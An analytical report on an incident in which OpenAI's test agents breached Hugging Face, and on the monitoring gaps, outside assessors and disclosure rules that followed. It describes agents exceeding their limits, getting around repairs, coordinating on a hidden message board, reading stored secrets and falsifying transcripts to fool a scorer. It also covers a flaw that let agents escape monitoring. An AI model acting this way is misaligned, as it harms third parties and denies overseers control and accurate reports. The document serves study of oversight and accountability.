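Only OpenAI has given an account of who knew what before the breach. METR's investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and the planned fixes. OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed is unflattering enough to be believable, but it doesn't prove that there were no others.

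### Three failures of oversight

Oversight failed here in three ways: monitors did not cover an activity, someone who noticed a problem did not raise it, and people who received a warning did not act on it.

The clearest failure was in coverage. OpenAI had misalignment monitors that read agents' written reasoning and actions, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a security tool that looks for suspicious network and account activity. In the earlier calculation, coverage of this evaluation was zero, so a clean record from the misalignment monitors would not have changed the estimated chance of serious misbehaviour.

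OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the gap arose because the company had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, which were internal deployments and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) in its most advanced models. That approach depends on ranking the risks correctly, and a hacking test with safeguards switched off turned out to be among the riskiest uses.

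The need to measure the models' full hacking ability doesn't justify the gap either, because OpenAI could have removed the refusals and kept the monitors. The test only works if the model is free to hack, but a monitor that only alerts people doesn't make the model worse at hacking.

The internal team's observation of the message board in late May was a warning that did not reach the leaders handling the incident on 5 July. OpenAI says only that the board and its significance "were not apparent" to those leaders, and does not say whether the team told anyone. The responders of 27 June had also seen the board, but the leaders did not learn of it from them either.

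Those leaders saw the problem as a compromised service, so they repaired it. If they had known that agents had been passing notes and getting onto the internet since May, across several training runs, they would have had more reason to suspect the models as well as the software. The model behind most of the attack had been trained while the first board existed. The repairs did not change what the model had learned, and its agents found a way around them in about a day.

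The decision of 27 June is the clearest case of a warning that was not acted on. The alert worked and responders correctly identified its source, yet the run continued. OpenAI's report doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons. They may have thought suspicious network activity was normal for agents in a hacking test, which would be an understandable mistake. But they risked much more by continuing the evaluation than by stopping it, which would have wasted some computing and delayed some results.

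Stopping that one run might not have prevented the breach, because the attack came from runs that started after the rebuild. The decision to resume evaluations on 7 July, within two days of taking the service offline, may have mattered more. By then responders knew that the agents' environment had allowed an administrator-level compromise. By contrast, OpenAI built new tests and monitoring that summer before it restored access to its long-running model.

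OpenAI says the monitoring it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to tune the monitors in its retrospective review to spot this kind of behaviour, and it does not say how much of that tuning went into the late-August system. Catching a known incident is a weaker test than catching an unfamiliar one. A page would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the agents. The alert of 27 June came well before the page in OpenAI's scenario would have, and it did not lead anyone to stop them.

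### Why the agents did it

In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". They went to extreme lengths to try to complete their evaluations.

The August accounts support this. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Training had contributed too, by sometimes rewarding agents that got around the limits of their environment. This behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

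METR's investigation found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the breach did not improve their scores.

Nothing in this explanation suggests that the agents wanted power or meant to harm Hugging Face. It fits the pattern METR had found in the spring, in which agents overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks. But at least some of the agents recognized the limits. One wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized", and then mentioned the goal of finding a solution. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. An agent with an ordinary goal and enough persistence can do serious damage, and Hugging Face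 had to clean up after the breach regardless of the agents' motive.

### The breach and the October flaw

No known source ties the flaw disclosed in October to this breach. There is also reason to doubt a link, at least for the attack itself, because OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on the evaluation and the agents had no need to hide from them.

Even so, the breach made the flaw harder to dismiss, because by October hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company. A year earlier, someone hearing that agents could escape monitoring might have answered that they had no reason to try, and that stories of AI models attacking real companies came from artificial tests. The six reports of misbehaviour that OpenAI published in September added further cases, and Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing.

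Many of the agents involved in the breach looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, because they thought the scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, and that there was little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. Both may be true, because a transcript can misreport an action that another log records correctly, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Either way, the agents were willing to hide their actions from an automated check, and an agent willing to do the same at work could have used the October flaw.

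It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary work. The main model was experimental, OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent, and only a few staff used it. In tests after the breach, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. Many of the agents that help OpenAI's researchers probably work in conditions more like those of its products than those of ExploitGym. The breach is therefore a strong reason to raise the earlier calculation's starting estimate for persistent agents with impossible tasks and few safeguards, but a weaker reason to raise it for an agent fixing a chart.

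### Wider monitoring

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. In August it began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach. It required monitoring of Astra, its next major model, whenever that model used tools. It also said it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

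OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, which gives any developer a reason not to monitor work that seems safe.

The company also now expects responders to pause the activity after an alert of the most severe kind, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Staff no longer have to be convinced of the danger before they stop a run. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before the report's entry for the 956 secrets.

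In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads", on its *Safety* news page. Such a tool had been promised in the technical report so that responders could quickly halt an evaluation wherever it was running.

However, the 30-minute rule applies to the misalignment monitors, and the alerts that reached OpenAI's staff in June and July came from security tools. In late August, OpenAI was still working out which security signals should trigger the same kind of response. It was also working out when employees who notice something strange, as the team did in May, must report it.

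## The difference between a fix announced and a fix verified

OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this. For now, outsiders have only the company's word that the October flaw is fixed. The most likely outside check is a second METR assessment of the monitoring system, which OpenAI has agreed to only in preliminary terms.

### Announced, tested and public

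A fix can come with three levels of assurance. The lowest is the company's announcement that it has fixed the flaw. The next is a test by an outsider, who tries the old exploit and variations on it against the repaired system. The highest is public evidence of who tested the fix, when, on which version of the system and with what result.

OpenAI's October statement only announces a fix. It is still some evidence that the fix works, because OpenAI knows its own system well and made the claim to an evaluator that might check it. If the statement is wrong, the most likely reason is an honest mistake like the one OpenAI made in July, when its agents got around its repairs to a compromised service in about a day.

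An outside test could reveal that a patch stops only the form of the exploit the researchers used, or that engineers applied it to only some systems. The test should take much less work than the original exercise, because the researchers already know what to try.

OpenAI's October statement could meet a standard that the company itself has published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a September document by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. The document defines a "safety claim" as a specific statement, bearing on a model's safety, that evidence can test. A company making one should state which risks and circumstances it applies to, what it assumes and where it stops holding. A "safety case" combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. The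 October statement, as Reuters reported it, is specific enough to test. To meet the standard in full, it would also need to state which systems the patches cover, when OpenAI applied them and what the company assumed in judging that they work.

Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. That objection is fair for a claim such as "our models are aligned", but it is much weaker for a patch, because a tester can check whether a known exploit still works. OpenAI's claim to have fixed the flaw is therefore among the easiest to check of its statements about the safety of its internal agents.

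### Flaws that nobody has found

Even a thorough test of the patches would reveal little about other weaknesses, because the researchers would be checking only flaws they had already found. The test would also cover only one version of the system. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring while the researchers were there, and new parts can introduce flaws.

There is a rough way to estimate how many flaws remain, which ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many of those fish carry marks. For a monitoring system, two teams search separately and compare their lists. If the first team finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is

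N ≈ ab / m.

In an invented example, one team finds 10 flaws and another finds 8, including 4 of the first team's 10. The second team therefore seems to find about 40% of the flaws that exist. If its 8 flaws are about 40% of the total, there are about 20 in all. The two teams have found 14 different flaws, so about 6 would still be undiscovered.

The estimate is usually too low because both teams will miss flaws that are hard for everyone to find. It is lower still when the teams think alike, since their lists overlap more than those of independent searchers would. A second search is useful even if it finds few new flaws, because nearly identical lists are modest evidence that the searchers are running out of flaws to find. If the lists barely overlap, many flaws probably remain undiscovered.

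The public has only one outside search to rely on, and a summary that mentions "several" vulnerabilities without listing them all. OpenAI could privately make a better estimate of the number of vulnerabilities by comparing its own red-teaming results with the internal report from METR and Redwood. An outside team with different methods would provide a better comparison than a second search by the same two researchers.

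### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

This goes well beyond what outside testers had done at OpenAI a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside groups testing early versions of models, experts in fields such as biology trying them on realistic tasks, and reviewers commenting on the company's methods. Nearly all of this work concerned the models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, including whether a company's monitors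 cover every use.

Of the new assessments whose size is public, the largest is by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with six person-weeks for the summer exercise that found the flaw. They will study whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

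*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms in which OpenAI promises Apollo selected public and unreleased models, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and "flagged behaviors" for the first of two stages. The October disclosure left open whether any agent used the exploit, and Apollo's question about internal deployment is close to that one. Flagged behaviour would be a poor source for the answer, because an agent that had hidden its actions from the monitors would not have been flagged.

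Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a shorter assignment. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work, starting in early December, on the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development. Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and can read the models' raw written reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

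Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will use its own software to help monitor and debug training runs. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is not acting as an auditor, because it reports mainly to OpenAI.

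METR's first task is to look for misalignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can examine versions of the model saved during training, transcripts of what the model did, and the monitoring records for that run. METR will set its own priorities within those limits.

OpenAI wrote that it had "preliminarily agreed" with METR to another assessment of its monitoring system, and linked to a proposal that METR had published on 14 October. It is unconfirmed whether this second assessment has begun.

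METR's second monitor assessment is the part of the programme most directly relevant to the October flaw. Transluce is examining tests, Goodfire is examining training, and METR's first task concerns a single training run. Apollo will see the monitoring systems, but its four questions are about models that subvert controls, and checking old patches isn't clearly part of its task. OpenAI could therefore complete most of the programme without anyone from outside trying the exploit again. Even METR's second monitor assessment would provide more assurance about the October fix only if METR retested the patches as well as looking for new flaws.

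### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "a great idea" on 12 September, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Mowshowitz treats Altman's response as a pledge to do the same, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls it a vow.

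The November programme falls short of that. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz says the same of the whole programme, but welcomes it as useful work with credible partners, which OpenAI was not forced to do. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement with weaker requirements, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

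Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

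The Hugging Face breach suggests why Slack and informal conversations matter. A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about it. An assessor reading test results or model transcripts could easily miss this kind of communication failure between staff, and would be much more likely to find it by reading staff messages or talking to someone on the team.

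OpenAI has reasons to be careful, because internal messages contain commercial secrets and private remarks about colleagues, and an evaluator may later work with a competitor. The company told NPR that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Ahmad wrote that OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

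The newness of the field doesn't explain much of the gap. At least one relevant standard exists, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which Transluce plans to use to document its working conditions. Apollo had published principles for embedded evaluation in September. Anthropic, which also had few settled practices to follow, had given outside evaluators wider access a month before OpenAI's announcement.

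OpenAI's promise to deepen access will be easier to judge in 2027, when Transluce's fuller assessment is due to start. The early signs are mixed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, so Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Researchers at Nightingale made a similar prediction. If they are right, the programme's biggest assessment could end without an answer, which would not show that the models are safe.

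### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced its version on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) writes in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that their access to tools and systems is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

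Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the demanding goal of closing the gap between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company itself understands. Under OpenAI's scheme, each assessor learns a good deal about one part of the company's work, and OpenAI sets the limits of that part. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

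The arrangement produced a public result within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern in the field about how close companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI without people. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Wide access therefore allowed outside testing, but only part of the evidence became public.

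Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' article on Anthropic's arrangement. A repeatable test would be particularly useful for a patched monitoring system because evaluators could run it again after every major change. A one-off search goes out of date, even when talented people carry it out.

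### What independence requires

An evaluator inside a company needs enough access to find problems, some control over which questions it asks, and funding that doesn't depend on what it finds. It also needs to know that neither it nor the employees who help it will suffer for what they report.

Anthropic's arrangement clearly gives assessors more access than OpenAI's. Transluce, for example, can ask OpenAI for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The terms partly make up for this by having Transluce report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, which gives readers at least a clue about where to be suspicious. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings.

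The choice of questions is harder to score. OpenAI's assessors have had some influence over it, since Apollo Research's four questions closely follow the interests it already had. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising the work around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or refute. This makes a company commit to something definite, but it can draw attention away from anything the company hasn't thought to make a claim about. OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not cover the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, so an assessor who tested only the company's claims about its monitored activities would have had little reason to look there.

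METR's broader access at Anthropic makes it easier to investigate unexpected findings. Amodei's commitment, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), also gives evaluators a wide role, including verifying that the company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents and examining how it trains models. But six people still have to choose what to examine. According to Apollo's principles, embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. This concern applies to both companies.

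The nonprofits' funding leaves them fairly independent of OpenAI. METR takes no money from AI companies, and Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment. In 2025 OpenAI said it offered payment to all its outside assessors and never made it depend on the results. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz notes a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Declining that much money is some evidence of independence, but a company OpenAI considered buying is still an odd choice of auditor. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

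Close ties can compromise an evaluator, just as money can. Gyges argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, and quotes its acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

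These ties could bias METR in either direction. Friendships at a company might make an evaluator too lenient, and a shared fear of AI might make it too alarmed. Few people can red-team an AI monitoring system, and many of them know each other, so a rule as strict as the accountants' could exclude everyone qualified to do the work. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds is a more practical remedy. OpenAI's scheme has the advantage of spreading assessments across four organisations, though each of them sees only a part.

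Both companies are weakest on evaluators' freedom from reprisal. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away when it dislikes what they find. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has acknowledged that it depends on good relations with companies, and even without a threat, an evaluator knows that its access could end.

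The more pressing worry at OpenAI concerns employees. In early October the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Koch writes that Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

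OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust". Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an error by OpenAI's IT staff, and reported it within minutes. All three say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. An outsider can't tell from these accounts who is right, and a company may legitimately fire people who leak secrets.

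The firings can discourage employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct. Someone who has noticed a gap in monitoring now has to work out which conversations the company would consider improper. If that person isn't on Apollo's approved list and approaches Apollo, OpenAI will hear about it before they can say much. OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting any employee speak to an assessor in confidence, with clear rules about which secrets remain off limits. The METR and Redwood researchers relied partly on staff interviews in the summer, and a future team checking the patches would need employees to be just as willing to talk.

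## How much to publish about a flaw in oversight

If METR tests OpenAI's monitoring system again, the two organisations will have to decide how much of the results to publish. After the summer exercise, OpenAI's staff got a 61-page report and everyone else got a summary. There are good arguments for publishing more and for publishing less, but they mostly concern different kinds of information.

### The case for publishing

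People outside OpenAI have an interest in whether the company can control its agents, but they have little evidence to judge by. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than other systems people rely on. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reports that OpenAI itself believes decisions about AI's future should rest on evidence that outsiders can check.

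The argument assumes that a company left to itself would publish too little, and the episode in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki supports that. Researchers led by the Nightingale group found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their report on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, which it published 11 days later. A flaw in internal monitoring leaves no such posts for outsiders to find, so they would probably never learn of one that the company did not disclose.

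The strongest objection to publishing is that it harms companies that allow outside scrutiny. OpenAI let two outsiders examine its monitoring and got headlines about flaws, which a company can avoid by letting nobody in. METR's study of four companies found monitoring systems that could be disabled or fooled, so OpenAI's is unlikely to be the only one with gaps. Readers who conclude from the October disclosure that OpenAI is worse than its rivals may be wrong, and the rivals may decide to keep evaluators out. This is a better argument for examining more companies than for publishing less about one, but companies can refuse to join a voluntary scheme.

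Publication can also prompt other developers to check their own systems. This helps only if their monitors share weaknesses with OpenAI's and the published account is specific enough to act on. A confidential warning would serve those developers better because it could include technical details that their engineers need and the public doesn't. But the list of recipients may omit smaller or foreign developers, and a public notice would give them a reason to check too.

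Companies may also fix flaws sooner if they know a report is coming. This assumes that OpenAI would otherwise be slow, which it might not be, since misbehaving agents are likely to harm the company itself, as they did in July. But that month it also resumed its cybersecurity evaluations within days of a compromise, so it doesn't always put safety ahead of continuing its work. A fixed publication date would put pressure on the company whether or not the report included technical details.

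### The case for holding back

Details of a flaw could help an attacker only if the attacker can reach the system and the flaw, or a similar one, still exists. Few people could reach OpenAI's monitoring system, because they would have to work at the company or break into its network. A successful patch removes most of the remaining danger, so the obvious objection to secrecy is that it has no purpose once the company has fixed the flaw.

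No outsider has confirmed that the October fix works, however, and a description of one flaw can help people find others. OpenAI has a defensible reason to keep the details private as long as nobody retests the patches, which gives it an awkward incentive to avoid a retest.

An AI model might also read the details, either in its training data or through a web search during a task. To benefit, it would have to connect what it read with the system monitoring it and have some reason to avoid being watched. Both are plausible. METR concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so agents sometimes look for information about the systems that judge them. Publication is also hard to undo, because copies of an article stay online and may enter training data for years.

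An agent capable of using such an article might well find the flaw without it, since OpenAI's agents already work on the company's code. Agents may also be able to read the more detailed 61-page report that went to OpenAI's staff. In July, they read 956 of the company's stored secrets. Cutting details from the public version does little good if agents can open the internal one. Publication is probably most dangerous with models that can't quite find a flaw themselves but could follow a description of it.

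Both of these worries are about how a flaw works. The public still doesn't know when the flaw appeared, when OpenAI patched it, which systems the patch covers, or whether anyone has searched the older records, and these facts would be of almost no use to an attacker. There may be exceptions. If OpenAI admitted that it had kept no records for a certain fortnight, an employee who had misused an agent during that time would know the evidence was gone. But in general OpenAI can publish the dates and the results of a search without revealing how the flaw works.

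### Coordinated disclosure

The standard way to handle this conflict in computer security is coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Many set a deadline and publish when it passes, even if the maker has done nothing. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days.

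OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws that the company finds in other organisations' open-source and commercial software, including flaws that AI agents discover. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* gives the company's rule on going public: "non-public first, unless the details demand otherwise".

The procedure fits OpenAI's monitoring system only in part. It depends on a private report keeping the flaw from attackers while the maker works on a fix. But here the possible attacker is OpenAI's own AI, which works inside the company that receives the report. Agents write much of OpenAI's code, so one could even help write the patch. Keeping the flaw private would therefore mean restricting what agents can read inside the company, as well as what METR publishes.

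When a browser maker announces a flaw, users can protect themselves by installing the update, and makers often withhold the details a little longer for those who are slow to do so. Nobody outside OpenAI can install a patch for its monitoring system, so publication wouldn't directly protect outsiders, but it would give them a better basis for judging the company. OpenAI also has no slow users to wait for, so it could allow publication as soon as it had repaired its own systems and someone had tested the repair. The closest equivalent to slow users would be other AI developers with similar weaknesses. OpenAI's patch wouldn't help them, so they would need a private warning and time to make their own repairs.

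The biggest difference is who controls publication. An independent finder can publish when the deadline passes, and this threat makes the deadline effective. METR and Redwood had agreed in advance that OpenAI could remove sensitive information. In this respect, their exercise was more like a penetration test, in which a company hires specialists to break into its systems and normally keeps their report private.

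The October disclosure falls somewhere between a penetration test and coordinated disclosure. OpenAI got the full report and the public got the main finding, which is more than the public learns from most penetration tests. METR published on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended on 11 August. That is an ordinary interval for software security, although Project Zero's 90 days start when the maker receives the report, and OpenAI may not have received it on 11 August.

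An earlier notice was possible. In 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which maker and product it affected and when the deadline would expire, without technical details. A similar notice in August could have been a short statement that outsiders had found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring and would publish an account by a certain date. It would have given agents and insiders little they could use beyond the knowledge that flaws existed.

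### What outside assessors may publish

Constantin reports that the principles OpenAI published in September for outside assessments give AI companies time to fix problems before findings are published and let them request redactions. In November OpenAI included "responsible disclosure periods" in the protocols for its embedded assessors. Giving companies time to fix a flaw is reasonable, but that time needs a limit. Without one, the flaws that are hardest to fix would stay unpublished the longest, and some of those will be the most serious.

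Apollo Research has published its terms in some detail. It will write one report on its question about training and another on its other three questions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

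A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns from OpenAI's employees. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as a log. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing one employee's mistake as fact. It is less suitable for failures of monitoring, because the engineer may be reporting that the records needed to confirm the claim are missing.

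Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and says OpenAI's agreement to it is an essential part of the pilot. A public dispute has already shown why this right matters. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but they know about it months before the pilot is due to end and can read Apollo's reports with it in mind.

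METR and Redwood had no comparable right to describe what OpenAI cut from their October summary. Yet METR had opened its August account of the Hugging Face breach by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the account's conclusions. A statement like that reveals no secrets, and it is hard to see what OpenAI gained by not allowing METR to describe the cuts in October.

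Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see the text in advance and can request cuts. The agreement also bars publication of any results about internal-only models, though Transluce can give them to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found something alarming in a model that only OpenAI's staff use, the public would have to rely on the company or that committee to disclose it. The ban is broader than secrecy requires, because OpenAI itself publishes such findings. All six cases it disclosed in September involved unreleased research models or training runs.

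### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

OpenAI published those six cases on 16 September along with a framework for disclosing future ones. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks for reporting. OpenAI is to report a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer, and these will generally be complex and involve other organisations. The company may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

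OpenAI says it favours transparency even when it is unsure how significant an incident is. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks the company should disclose a case, the employee can appeal to senior leadership. There is no further appeal, so outsiders may never hear of a case that senior leadership also decides to keep private.

The two faster tracks have short deadlines, but these don't make the company notice a case sooner. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it.

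The framework doesn't seem to cover a monitoring flaw that no agent has used, like the October exploit. The examples in AsiaOne's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behaviour, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) concern what models do, such as finding new ways to act without authorisation or to coordinate with other models.

If an agent had used the October exploit once during a test and done no harm, the framework would probably apply, since the six published cases also came from training and testing. But because people found the exploit first, the framework seems to require nothing, even though the flaw was just as dangerous.

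A company has a reasonable case for leaving such flaws out. If it published every weakness in its defences, the list would be long, much of it trivial and some of it useful to attackers. Few companies publish their internal security audits.

Monitoring is a special case, however, because the framework relies on it. OpenAI can report only the misbehaviour that somebody notices, and its monitors are one of the main ways to notice it. An exploit that hides agents' actions could reduce the number of reports and make the models look better behaved than they are. Anyone using the reports to judge OpenAI's models would need to know when the monitors had a serious gap, how much activity it affected, and whether the company had since checked its older records. OpenAI could publish this after a fix without explaining how the flaw worked.

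The framework may still change. OpenAI says it wants to work with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators to develop more objective criteria for disclosure. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hopes its voluntary reports will inform "shared standards and regulations".

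## What law and voluntary commitments require for internal use

OpenAI's reporting framework seems to require nothing when people find an exploit before an agent uses it. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also deal with internal use, and OpenAI signed a national accord on AI safety in September 2026. Would any of these have required anyone to find, report or fix the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring?

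Some duties, such as reporting, begin only after an incident, while the duty to maintain working safeguards applies all the time. The October flaw was in a safeguard, OpenAI's internal monitoring, and there was no known incident, so the duties to maintain safeguards matter most.

| | In force in July 2026? | Duty to find the flaw | Duty to report it | Duty to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only if OpenAI's published framework promised such tests | Not as an incident, unless an agent had used it and raised the risk of catastrophe | Only if the framework promised it |
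| New York's RAISE Act | No | As in California, from 2027 | As in California, but faster | As in California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, but without fines | Implied by a general duty to assess risks | Possibly | Implied by a general duty to reduce risks |
| White House accord | No | Yes, but voluntary | Only to the company's board | Yes, but voluntary |

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. OpenAI meets both thresholds on any plausible estimate.

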